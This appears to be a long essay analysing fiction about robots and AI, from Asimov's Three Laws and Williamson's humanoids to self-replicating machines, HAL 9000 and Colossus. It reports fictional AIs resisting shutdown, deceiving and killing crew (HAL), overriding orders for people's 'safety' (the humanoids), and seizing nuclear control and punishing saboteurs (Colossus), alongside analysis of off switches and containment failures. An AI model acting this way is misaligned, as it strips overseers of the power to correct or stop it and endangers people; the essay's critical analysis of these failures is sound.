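The Laws require a robot to protect and obey human beings but don't define "human being." Asimov built "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) around that gap, and took the title from the psalm line "What is man, that thou art mindful of him?" In the version in *The Complete Robot* (1982), Keith Harriman, the research director of U.S. Robots, wants to bring robots to Earth, where the law bans them. Robots in space have worked only with experts, but on Earth they would also meet children, criminals and fools, and Harriman doesn't want them to obey everyone equally.

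Harriman's solution is the JG series, robots nicknamed George that learn to weigh an order by the intelligence, maturity and responsibility of the person giving it. Critics object that a robot has no right to rank people. He gives up on persuading them and secretly asks George Ten to find an answer.

George Ten asks to talk to the previous model, George Nine, and the two suggest starting with simple machines that don't look human. Wikipedia's *—That Thou art Mindful of Him* describes these as robot birds and insects that would monitor and correct ecological problems, so that people would gradually get used to robots. The company takes the advice. The Georges are left together in storage, where they consider which human beings they should respect most. They judge by mind and character and ignore the body, and each picks the other.

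The Georges haven't broken any of the Laws. Harriman told them to judge people by their qualities, and he didn't list being made of flesh as one of them. A biological definition would have excluded robots, but a robot still wouldn't have known whether to obey a child, which was the problem Harriman set out to solve. He also made the mistake of keeping the project secret, so nobody else could examine the Georges' reasoning.

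Harriman tells George Ten that the world's Machines eventually shut themselves down because they had decided that people were becoming dependent on them and that this was harmful. In 1950 Calvin used the First Law to explain why the Machines had to protect themselves, and in 1974 Asimov used it to explain why they had to shut down. Because the First Law can justify both, it is little help in predicting what a powerful machine will do.

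### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) appeared in the magazine *Astounding* four months after "Little Lost Robot". Its small black robots, the humanoids, have a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* argues that this directive covers the same basic points as the Three Laws. The directive doesn't mention self-preservation, but a humanoid has a reason to survive so that it can keep guarding people.

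Underhill sells simpler household robots in a small town. The humanoids arrive, offer to work for nothing and soon put him out of business. They take over the police and the banks, and then his house, where they forbid cooking and carpentry because someone might get hurt. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the result as a world in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is off limits. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who are unhappy with this.

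The humanoids always put guarding people before obeying them, although the directive doesn't specify which comes first. People can have any meal or chair they like, but not a sharp knife. The humanoids refuse every order that would give people back control of their lives, but they have never stopped following their inventor's instructions.

The inventor is Underhill's lodger, Sledge, who built the humanoids on another planet after a terrible war. He feared that someone would misuse them, so he made their directive impossible to change, even for himself. He and Underhill try and fail to destroy the distant machine that controls the humanoids. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and believes that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill hurriedly says that he is happy too, and is left with nothing to do but sit with his hands folded.

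Asimov and Williamson both wrote about a robot's duty to prevent harm. Asimov's robots drag physicists out of harmless gamma fields for the same reason that Williamson's humanoids take away kitchen knives. When people at Hyper Base remove the duty, they get a robot that could let a weight fall on someone. In Williamson's story the duty stays in place, and the humanoids stop people from doing anything at all. The physicists at Hyper Base needed a narrower rule, perhaps that a robot should prevent only serious harm, or step in only when the person hadn't chosen the risk. But the robot would then have to judge how serious a danger was and what the person had really chosen, and Williamson's humanoids would trust their own judgment on both.

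The Machines are gentler than the humanoids because they let people keep working and believe that humans are in charge. But the humanoids' victims at least know what has happened to them, until the humanoids operate on their brains.

### A solution or a source of plots

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) calls the Laws a literary device that Asimov developed to show the flaws of such a system, not to propose a code of ethics. Many people who write about AI now take this view, but it makes Asimov sound more sceptical than he was. In 1964 he argued sincerely that robots would have safeguards, as other machines do. In *The Complete Robot* he writes proudly that AI researchers have told him the Laws will be a good guide, and that real factory robots have built-in safety features.

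But Asimov also needed stories to sell. In *The Rest of the Robots*, as quoted by the University of Michigan, he says the Laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply conflicts, and that to his relief he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. Asimov also admits that he began writing about robots to help pay his college fees, and was certain he would never live to see a real one.

Asimov seems to have believed in safeguards in general and to have valued the Three Laws for their loopholes. He needed the loopholes, since a perfect set of Laws would have ended the series. He arranged for the Laws to go wrong in an interesting way and, usually, for someone to put things right by the last page, so the stories are poor evidence about whether safeguards work.

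Asimov also wrote a robot story that does not reassure the reader. He sorts robot stories into Robot-as-Menace, in which the robots are frightening, and Robot-as-Pathos, in which we pity them. He intended his first robot story to be a Pathos story, but while writing it he began to imagine robots as industrial products with safety features, which fit neither category. Yet he calls his later story of the two Georges clearly a Menace story, even though he kept strictly to the Three Laws in it.

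### Criticism of the Laws

The Laws became so famous that the European Parliament mentioned them in a 2017 resolution on robotics, but roboticists and philosophers have criticised them for decades. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) says they rest on three flawed assumptions: that programmers are willing to build them in, that programmers can do so, and that the machine can't get beyond them by itself. Asimov's own stories contain a counterexample to each. The government pays to have the First Law shortened at Hyper Base, nobody can inspect the Machines, and the Georges reinterpret the word "human" to include themselves.

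*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* objects that machines are extremely literal, while applying three short rules takes common sense, especially when one rule conflicts with itself. If a driverless car will hit one person or another whatever it does, the First Law forbids both choices. The usual reply is to use the Laws to rank options. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a program that did this with two or three possible tasks at a time, so that its developers could check that it always picked the least bad one. They used the Laws only as a test case, "despite their obvious shortcomings". Ranking deals with the deadlock, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and how much of it each option involves.

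Vanderelst and Winfield ran into this when they programmed the Laws into a real humanoid robot and gave it goals that conflicted with them. Their system evaluated the results of the robot's actions and checked them for violations of the Laws, according to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020). The paper calls the robot's sense of ethics "extremely fragile", because everything depends on how the programmers score the outcomes. Suppose they try to put the First Law above obedience by setting a penalty of 10 points for injuring someone and 3 for disobeying. The robot will still obey an order that has a 20 per cent chance of injuring someone, because the expected penalty is only 2. If the programmers raise the penalty for an injury to 20, the expected penalty becomes 4 and the robot refuses.

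Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) argue in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* that if a maker has to install the Laws to protect himself, robots must be dangerous in general, which is the belief Asimov wanted to dispel. Asimov could answer that a safety valve doesn't make a pressure cooker an enemy. That answer works for the robots he describes in his introductions, but not for the ones Calvin describes, which would kill us if they could.

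The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued in 2008 that the Laws would be wrong even if they worked. Her main example comes from Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which two bullies order Andrew, a gentle, intelligent robot, to undress and then talk about taking him apart. He can't refuse, because the Laws rank obedience above his own safety. Anderson thought that a being like Andrew shouldn't be a slave, and that people who got used to treating him as one might treat other people badly too. Someone who doubts that machines can feel anything could dismiss the first point, but the second would still apply.

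### What the stories do about numbers

None of the Laws mentions reproduction. A robot that builds a second robot hasn't injured anyone or disobeyed an order, so in Asimov's world people have to limit the number of robots. U.S. Robots, the main manufacturer, leases its robots rather than selling them, and governments ban robots from most of Earth. The company makes the modified Nestors only after the government swears that it wants just twelve and will destroy them when the project ends. Čapek's managers also control the supply, but they sell to anyone who asks.

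These limits are political and commercial, and Asimov's characters often push against them. The company wants robots on Earth because it can't prosper without that market. The Georges' plan also depends on robot birds and insects being everywhere before anyone objects. When robots have to act as a group, Asimov usually puts one of them in command. In "Catch That Rabbit" (1944), a mining robot directs six others as if they were its fingers.

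A robot has a child in only one of the stories discussed here, "First Law" (1956). Donovan tells a tall story in a bar about a robot on one of Saturn's moons that left him to die in a storm because it was protecting its young. He asks what even the First Law is "compared with the holy ties of mother love". Asimov meant it as a joke, and doesn't explain how a metal robot could become a mother. But the story returns to the old fear about the creature's mate in *Frankenstein*, because the robot puts its offspring ahead of a human life.

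Williamson's humanoids multiply without such feelings. They have spread to one planet after another because there are always more people to look after. The First Law could have the same effect if a robot took its duty to prevent harm seriously enough. The robot would have a reason to build another as long as anyone was unguarded, and the First Law would override an order to stop.

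## Von Neumann, Dick, Dneprov and Lem: machines that copy themselves

In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", the inventor Sledge can attack the one distant machine that controls all his humanoids. He would have no such target if every humanoid carried the instructions for making more. Butler's steam engines and Čapek's robots depended on instructions that people kept. In 1948 the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann explained how a machine could carry the instructions for making a copy of itself.

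### Von Neumann's four parts

Von Neumann's lecture in Pasadena, published as *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, starts from a puzzle. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the equipment to carry out that description. The builder should therefore be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation simpler than the last. But animals have young as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced more complicated animals from simpler ones.

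His answer is a machine with four parts:

- The constructor builds any machine that its instructions describe.
- The copier duplicates any instructions it receives.
- The controller tells the other two when to work.
- The instructions describe the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The machine floats in a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the instructions, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the new machine. The new machine has all four components and can copy itself in the same way.

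The machine has to use the instructions twice, once to build from and once to copy. If it only built from them, its offspring would have no instructions and could not reproduce. Adding a description of the instructions to the instructions wouldn't solve this, because the description would need a description too, and so on for ever. Copying avoids the problem because the copier doesn't have to interpret the instructions, just as a photocopier can copy a page in any language.

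Von Neumann compared the instructions to a gene, and biologists later found that cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. He expected the comparison to fail in one respect, because a gene probably gives general cues rather than a complete description.

The copier also reproduces its own mistakes. A mistake in the part of the instructions that describes the copier will probably leave the offspring sterile. But the instructions can also describe something the machine makes besides its offspring, such as a drill. A mistake in that part changes the drill but leaves the machine able to reproduce, so all its descendants make the altered drill. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann wanted such changes. He hoped that machines would become more complex over the generations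 and eventually solve difficult problems.

Some changes will spread without anyone wanting them to. If most machines take 24 hours to copy themselves and a mistake produces one that takes 23, its line will double 31 times in 30 days instead of 30, giving it twice as many descendants as an ordinary machine. None of the four parts needs a mind, so the machines can multiply and evolve without any hostility toward their makers.

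The theory is a long way from a working machine. It doesn't cover fuel or repairs, and it assumes the parts are already floating nearby. Before he died in 1957, von Neumann worked out only one version in detail, a pattern of about 200,000 squares on a grid. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until the 1990s.

### Thirty doublings

If a one-kilogram machine copies itself once a day, every copy does the same, and none breaks, there are 2ⁿ machines after n days. The last column of the table assumes just enough metal for 30 doublings.

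| Day | Machines | Total weight | Share of the metal used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 tonne | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1,000 tonnes | 0.1% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | about 34,000 tonnes | 3% |
| 29 | 536,870,912 | about 540,000 tonnes | 50% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 1.1 million tonnes | 100% |

Someone who becomes worried when the machines have used 3 per cent of the metal has five days left. People have to destroy half of the machines every day just to keep the number steady. If they destroy 40 per cent, the population grows by a fifth each day instead of doubling. There are then about 240 machines on day 30 instead of a billion, and the population reaches a billion on day 114.

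At this rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth after 83 days, but they would run out of accessible metal long before that, and probably out of energy too. The mathematician Edward Moore pointed out in 1956 that a solar-powered machine needs energy in proportion to its weight but collects it in proportion to its surface, so it would have to be small or very thin. The machines would also get in each other's way, and on a planet they would have to get rid of their waste heat. These limits would end the growth, but it could do enormous damage first.

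### "Crabs on the Island"

In Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), the machines multiply to their limit within days, as their inventor planned. Dneprov was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press' *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018). His engineer, Cookling, lands on a desert island with ten crates and an assistant, Bud, who narrates. They spread metal around the island and release one mechanical crab. The next morning there are two, and a delighted Cookling tells Bud, "It was born during the night!"

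Cookling wants to drop the crabs on an enemy country, where they would eat the tanks and guns and turn them into more crabs. He expects that when the island's metal runs out, the crabs will have to take each other apart to go on breeding, and that the best designs will survive. The schooner is due back in three weeks. If the crabs doubled every day, there would be two million by then. But half a tonne of metal would make only about 500 one-kilogram crabs, and they would use it up on the ninth day. For the rest of the three weeks, they could breed only by taking each other apart.

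The crabs do evolve. Taylor and Dorin describe an arms race that ends when a large crab notices the metal in Cookling's false teeth and kills him for it. The crab is collecting metal, as Cookling designed it to, so it hasn't turned against its maker in the sense of Asimov's phrase "Frankenstein complex".

Cookling wrongly assumes that a contest among the crabs will produce the kind he wants, but which crabs win depends on their surroundings. Against an enemy's parked tanks he would need crabs that breed quickly, while on an island without spare metal, the winners are the crabs that are best at killing other crabs.

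The crabs also never unite, although they all descend from the same machine and would all benefit from getting off the island. Every crab is made of the metal the others need to build more crabs, so once the supply on the island runs out, a crab gains nothing from company, unlike Shelley's lonely creature.

### "Second Variety"

The machines in Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) are much better at working together. The Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war when the other side, whose governments have fled to the Moon, releases the claws. These are small metal spheres that have spinning blades and hunt by body heat. Automatic factories deep underground build and repair them and design new types, and people stay away because of the danger. The factories do the reproducing for all the other machines, like the few breeding classes that Butler's philosopher imagined.

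Each soldier on the Western side wears a radiation tab on his wrist that disables any claw nearby. Claws attack anyone without a tab, whatever uniform he has on. The factories then start lining their new models with lead, which stops the tabs from working. The machines go on killing, and can now attack Western soldiers too. A Polish soldier, Rudi, says that they are still "carrying out the original idea".

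The new models look human and exploit pity, so they work best on decent people. The First Variety is a wounded soldier on crutches who begs to be let into a bunker, and the Third is a thin boy called David with a teddy bear. Nobody has identified the Second. Once one of the machines is inside a bunker, it lets in hundreds more.

Major Hendricks, an American, walks to the Russian lines for talks and finds three survivors, Rudi, Klaus and a young woman called Tasso. Klaus decides that Rudi is the Second Variety and shoots him, but Rudi's body is flesh and bone. Later Tasso shoots Klaus, who bursts apart, scattering gears. She persuades Hendricks to tell her how to find the Moon Base and leaves in the only ship, which has one seat. Hendricks then reads the plate inside Klaus, which identifies Klaus as the Fourth Variety, and sees a line of identical Tassos coming towards him.

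The machines finally give Russians and Americans a reason to join forces, but they can't do so safely when any of them might be a machine. Copies of a single variety, meanwhile, cooperate perfectly without having to trust each other.

Hendricks takes some comfort from the bombs that the Tassos carry. Tasso used one earlier against a crowd of Davids and Wounded Soldiers, and Hendricks concludes that the Second Variety built it to destroy the other varieties. He may be right, but the explosion badly injured him too, so the bomb also works on people, and Tasso may have thrown it to win his trust. In the group that finally comes for him, a Wounded Soldier and several Davids walk peacefully alongside two Tassos. The varieties are preparing to fight each other at the end of the story, but they still hunt humans together.

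Dick doesn't explain why the varieties would fight one another. Dneprov's crabs compete for metal, but the varieties don't seem to be short of anything. Perhaps machines that know only how to kill will kill one another when they run out of people. Hendricks had wondered earlier whether they might become a new society after the war, and Rudi replied that they were only "machines with a job". The bomb suggests both were partly right, since the machines have become a society but are already arming for a civil war.

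### "Autofac"

The automatic factories in Dick's *Autofac* (1955) do harm unintentionally. An institute set up the network during a world war to supply people with food, clothes and tools. The war is over, but driverless trucks still deliver the goods, and the factories are using up the planet's minerals. The survivors want to take over but can't get their message through to the network. When they smash a delivery, the truck unloads a second one. Finally they complain that the milk is "pizzled", a word they have made up, and the factory, unable to interpret the complaint, sends a machine that can talk.

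This machine tells them that the network will shut down when its production "merely duplicates outside production". The makers did provide for a shutdown, but people cannot meet the condition, because the network supplies everything and controls the equipment and raw materials they would need to start their own production. The survivors beat the machine to pieces. A repair team takes away the remains, and an identical machine walks in and explains that such damage is against human interests because materials are scarce.

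The remark about scarcity gives O'Neill, one of the survivors, the idea of setting the factories against each other. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, so he piles up all the tungsten the settlements can find halfway between them. Pittsburgh's machines get there first, Detroit's ram them, and both factories send for weapons and form alliances against other factories rather than against humans. Unlike Domin's plan to divide the robots in *R.U.R.*, which depended on hatred, O'Neill's needs only a shortage.

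Thirteen months later the network is in ruins and so are the settlements, which have had no deliveries since the fighting began. People grow ragged wheat, weave coarse cloth and travel by horse and cart. They have finally started the outside production that the shutdown rule required, but little of the network is left to shut down. O'Neill asks whether this is what they wanted.

Deep in the wrecked Kansas City factory, O'Neill finds one sealed level still working. It is shooting small metal pellets full of microscopic machines into the sky. The machines in a pellet that landed nearby are already building a miniature copy of the factory. O'Neill thinks some pellets may be going fast enough to leave the Earth. His plan has had the same result as the axe in Goethe's poem, on a much larger scale. It has turned a few factories in fixed places into countless seeds in places he doesn't know.

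Some engineers found the idea plausible. In a 1957 lecture, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed a tiny "technical germ-cell" that could develop into an industrial plant, so that engineers would one day grow factories instead of building them. *From Idea to Reality* notes that the idea was already in Zuse's notebooks from 1941, so he didn't get it from Dick.

### *The Invincible*

Dick's machines get cleverer as they evolve, but in *The Invincible* (1964), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the clever machines have died out. A powerful spaceship lands on the desert planet Regis III to look for a missing ship. The searchers find it with plenty of food and water on board, but everyone is dead. Something had wiped the men's memories, leaving them as helpless as newborns.

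The cause is a cloud of tiny metal "flies". A single fly can do almost nothing, but when disturbed, the flies gather in enormous numbers and produce a magnetic field that erases brains and computers. The ship's most formidable robot vehicle, the Cyclops, goes out to fight the cloud with an antimatter weapon. The cloud scrambles its computer, and the crew have to destroy the Cyclops when it comes back and attacks them.

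Lauda, one of the scientists, thinks that a ship from another civilisation landed there millions of years ago and that its robots outlived its crew. They repaired themselves, made more of their kind and began to compete. The large, intelligent machines needed a lot of energy and materials, while the small ones could run on very little sunlight, replace their losses and join together when attacked. The small ones eventually destroyed nearly everything else on land, including the intelligent robots.

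Nobody in the novel can confirm this, but it is a sound use of natural selection, which favors whatever leaves the most copies in a particular place. Intelligence takes resources, and a machine that can survive without it has more left for copying itself. Swarms are still not certain to win. On Earth, bacteria far outnumber people, but large brains evolved too.

Evolution in computers gives Lauda's theory some support. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s. Small programs in Tierra compete for the memory and processing time they need to copy themselves, and they occasionally make errors in copying. Ray saw faster and more efficient programs evolve, and also parasites, which were too short to reproduce alone and used their neighbours' code. Most systems of this kind produce many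 new forms early on and few later. Ray's results suggest that competition to copy can favour short programs over clever ones, although a computer's memory is much simpler than a planet.

The flies complicate the idea of an alliance because they act together better than any other machines in these stories, yet no fly has chosen to join the others or could explain why it should. They survived a war in which machines exterminated other machines. The original robots might have made an alliance, but multiplication ended that possibility and produced a swarm with no members to negotiate with.

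Rohan, the ship's navigator, realizes that revenge would be pointless, because the cloud doesn't hate the crew or want anything from them, and it leaves alone whatever doesn't disturb it. He thinks people should leave Regis III to the flies, which they can do because, unlike O'Neill, they have another planet to go home to.

### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers have mostly wanted self-reproducing machines for the same reason Cookling did, to get many machines by building only a few. In his 1956 article, Moore proposed "artificial living plants" that would float on the sea or stand on the shore, build copies of themselves from air, water and soil, and be harvested for their materials. He wanted their number to double faster than money does at compound interest. He also wanted to prevent them from evolving, in case they developed "undesirable characteristics".

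Preventing evolution means preventing copying mistakes, and von Neumann had already shown how to make mistakes rare. In the discussion after his lecture, he imagined a machine that makes one error in ten billion operations, and so about 100 errors in a job of a trillion. If three such machines compare results after every step and go with the majority, the chance of a wrong result falls to about one in 33 million. But if copying took a trillion operations, a population that grew to a billion would still contain about 30 faulty copies. Most would probably be harmless or sterile, but a single faulty copy that reproduced well could start a new line.

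In the summer of 1980, a group of researchers brought together by NASA in Santa Clara, California, designed a self-reproducing factory for the Moon. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) argues that the Earth's fuel and best ores are becoming scarce, that the Moon has plenty of minerals, and that the factory should be as automatic as possible because human workers on the Moon would be expensive and in danger. Freitas (1981) describes how the factory could grow from a 100-ton "seed".

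Freitas devotes part of the paper to "closure", the question of how much of itself the factory can make. The team thought the hardest parts, such as electronics, might have to come from Earth at first. An engineer would see this as a defect, but it would also let people control the factories' growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one factory to begin with, that every factory builds another each year, and that each new one needs four tons of parts from Earth. After ten years there would be 1,024 factories, and people would have sent more than 4,000 tons of parts. They could halt the growth at any time by sending no more. Čapek's managers hoped to use old Rossum's manuscript in the same way. People would lose this control if a factory achieved full closure.

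People could also keep control of the factory's decisions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests that operators could run early versions remotely and that later ones might control themselves completely. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in the same book (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), thought that such machines belonged in the parts of the solar system that are "inhospitable to man". Uncontrolled copying on the Moon would be less dangerous than on Earth, at least until the machines could travel. The NASA team recommended starting a small laboratory demonstration at once and having a factory on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, but NASA hasn't built one.

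### Grey goo

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a similar danger on Earth in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He predicted machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, he calculated, there would be 68 billion after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of chemicals first. He warned that tough replicators that could feed on ordinary matter might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust. People called this the "grey goo" problem. Drexler explained that the machines need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to emphasize that replicators could outcompete every living thing and still be less interesting than a weed, a point Lem had already made with his flies.

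The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that the self-replicating machines of the grey goo scenario could never work, because no mechanical fingers could be small enough to place atoms one at a time, and the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler rejected the objection, pointing out that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells build complicated molecules without fingers.

Drexler changed his mind about what engineers would want to build. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argues that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that can move around and copy themselves. A desktop factory could do the work with tools fixed in place, and people would have to supply its power, instructions and special chemicals. It could make the parts for another factory, so the number of factories could still grow quickly, but only while people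 kept supplying them. Drexler told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

The argument is persuasive about accidents, because a machine that can find food in the wild, digest it, protect itself and reproduce is much harder to design than one that sits on a desk, and a manufacturer has no reason to add those abilities. Drexler and Phoenix accept that somebody might add them on purpose, but they worry more about people using the technology to make weapons. Their proposal would not stop Cookling, who wants his crabs to find their own metal and carries the first supply ashore himself.

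## HAL, Colossus and Neuromancer: computers that disobey and combine

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter with five people aboard, three of them in hibernation, and kills four of the five. Unlike Dneprov's crabs, it cannot copy itself, and nothing else on the ship could join it in a revolt.

### HAL's mistake

HAL asks the mission commander, Dave Bowman, whether he has heard strange rumours about the mission. Bowman deflects the question, and seconds later HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna will fail within three days. Bowman brings the part inside and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL blames human error and suggests putting the part back to see whether it fails.

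An identical 9000 computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake and reports this to Mission Control. In Dick's "Second Variety", by contrast, copies of one model cooperate perfectly.

Bowman and Frank Poole, the other astronaut who is awake, shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them. They agree to disconnect HAL if the part turns out to work, but HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL kills him with a pod. While Bowman is out recovering the body, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleepers. It refuses to let Bowman back in: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it."

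Bowman gets in through a hand-operated emergency airlock, goes to HAL's memory room and removes the modules one by one while HAL pleads with him and says it is afraid. Unlike the rabbi of Chełm, who could no longer reach the golem's forehead, Bowman can reach HAL's memory because the ship's designers put it where a person can walk in with a tool.

### Why HAL kills

As HAL's voice fades, a recorded briefing starts. An object buried on the Moon has sent a signal towards Jupiter, and HAL was the only one on board who knew. The film doesn't connect this secret with the murders. Kubrick instead told the critic Joseph Gelmis that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility.

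Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, explains HAL's behaviour more fully in his novel of the same name, also from 1968. HAL's makers built it to handle information truthfully, and officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. The strain causes it to make mistakes. Because HAL has never slept, it doesn't know that it could wake again, and it takes disconnection for death. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, reaches much the same diagnosis. The crew's deaths would have removed HAL's need to deceive them.

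Kubrick's explanation accounts for the murders fairly well, but not for HAL's first mistake, because nobody had yet shown HAL to be fallible. Fear of disconnection has the same weakness, because the astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL only after the false report. Clarke's account explains both the mistake and the murders. It also fits the film, where HAL wrongly reports a fault in the antenna just after asking about the secret, and the antenna connects the ship with the people who ordered HAL to keep that secret. But a viewer who hasn't read Clarke could reasonably conclude that HAL simply broke down.

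Peter Hyams's film of the sequel, *2010* (1984), comes close to testing Clarke's explanation. The crew need HAL to fire the ship's engines, though this will probably destroy HAL. Chandra at first gives a false reason, and HAL keeps questioning the order. When Chandra tells the truth, HAL thanks him and agrees. If fear of death had been enough to make HAL kill, HAL should have refused.

*Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) includes HAL among the machines that become conscious and rebel by going beyond their programming. Clarke's HAL fits this description badly, since it kills while trying to follow all its programming at once. The officials could have prevented the conflict in its programming by telling the astronauts the secret or keeping it from HAL too.

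### Colossus finds Guardian

In the British writer D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), Charles Forbin designs an American defence computer and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own defences, so that no enemy can get in and disable it. Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel's claim that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it is running. The president is delighted to hand over the nuclear missiles to it, because a machine can't act out of fear or temper.

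In D. F. Jones's novel, Forbin has doubts. According to *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019), when a colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin replies that everyone else should have to read it, a joke aimed at the politicians who want the machine. In Joseph Sargent's film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Forbin, who built the machine, begins full of confidence. There the joke is aimed at him, because scientists are the ones who ought to read the book.

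Colossus soon prints a message nobody asked for. In the novel, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel*, it reads "FLASH THERE IS ANOTHER MECHANISM". The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, which American intelligence had missed. Colossus is doing its job well at this point, since a defence computer ought to notice an enemy's new one, although *Colossus* is often called a story of a machine exceeding its orders.

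In the film, Colossus then asks for a link to Guardian. Forbin dictates a refusal and tells it not to repeat the request. His team wait half an hour, nothing happens, and they decide that they are still in charge. The president grants the request anyway because he wants to learn what the Soviet machine can do. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *Colossus Forbin Project 1970* (2020), which reproduces much of the dialogue, suggests that Colossus may be exploiting this curiosity. That is possible, but the president already has reason to spy on the Soviet Union.

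The computers begin with multiplication tables and reach calculus in under an hour. They go on to a new statement about gravitation, and then to a language only they can read. The humans had planned to stop Colossus from sending anything secret, but they can't censor messages they don't understand. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a comic guide to film villains, notes the political irony that the Soviet machine is decentralised and the American one centralised.

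The two leaders, speaking through an interpreter, agree to cut the link. TCM's *The Forbin Project* attributes the decision to American strategists who feared the Soviet government might learn their secrets. The more serious problem is that neither government knows what the machines are planning.

### The missiles

When the link is cut, Colossus responds, "Action will be taken." The president tells it to obey its superiors. Colossus launches a missile at a Soviet oil complex, and Guardian launches one at an air force base in Texas. The Americans reconnect Colossus in time for it to shoot down the missile heading for Texas, but the Soviet technicians are still trying to reconnect Guardian when the other missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. The Soviet government blames a meteorite and announces that as many as 6,000 people may have died.

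*Evil AI @ The Movies* jokes that Colossus hardly needs its intelligence, since one rule would do: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." But Colossus would have had trouble applying this rule to Americans. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that it can launch the missiles but can't aim them, and its makers had presumably aimed them at the Soviet Union and its allies. Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, would have had the same trouble threatening the Soviets. If they cooperate, each can punish the other's government by firing at the country it was built to deter, so the alliance gives both machines a hold over their own makers.

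Several human decisions had made this possible, and later ones made it worse.

| Decision in the film | Reason | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans seal Colossus in and leave no way to switch it off | Nobody should be able to sabotage it | The power to stop it |
| They let it launch missiles without approval | It has no fear or temper | The power to veto an attack |
| Both governments allow the link | Each wants to learn about the other's machine | The chance to deal with each machine separately |
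| Both give in and restore the link | To stop the missiles | Any reason for the machines to doubt that threats work |
| Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer, Kuprin, on the machines' orders | To save Moscow | The man who knows Guardian best |

The first decision, to leave out an off switch, did the most damage. With a switch, the other decisions would have been dangerous but reversible. Sci-fi Interfaces calls it implausible that engineers would build such a machine without one, but the film does give a reason, which is that a Soviet agent could use any switch that Forbin could. Forbin never considers a switch that needs several people in different places, which would have been harder for an agent or a panicking president to misuse.

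After the missiles, Colossus keeps Forbin under watch day and night. He persuades it that he needs privacy in bed with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress and carries messages to his team. The American and Soviet governments plan together to replace the missiles' triggers with dummies over three years of routine servicing. If Colossus had a 2 per cent chance of noticing in any month (an invented figure), the plan would have about a 48 per cent chance of going unnoticed for all 36 months, and less if the monthly risk rose as Colossus got cleverer.

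Colossus then orders crews to re-aim the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, which gives the saboteurs an excuse to open every missile at once. They celebrate, but Colossus has been watching throughout. It has two programmers shot for trying to overload it, and later sets off two of the missiles in their silos.

### The peace of Colossus

By now the two computers share one voice. The essay *Colossus* describes the American machine as destroying Guardian, but in the film's dialogue the voice announces that the two have become one. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls their relationship an alliance. It is hard to tell how much of Guardian survives, since the combined machine still uses the Colossus logo.

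Colossus tells the world that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It promises to end famine and disease, and calls freedom an illusion. Like Williamson's humanoids, it still pursues its original purpose and refuses any order that would interfere. Control of the missiles and protection against sabotage are instrumental goals, so Colossus would have had a reason to seek them even if Forbin had built it to grow wheat.

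Sci-fi Interfaces takes Colossus's argument seriously. Wars have killed at least 150 million people, so a computer that only counts lives might accept thousands of deaths to prevent another war. The essay also gives a strong reply, that people got through the Cold War without a dictator. They were partly lucky, and Colossus could say that nobody should rely on luck. But Colossus never shows that a smaller threat would have failed. The deaths it causes at the oil complex also prevent nothing, and they come while the Soviet technicians are trying to do as it asked.

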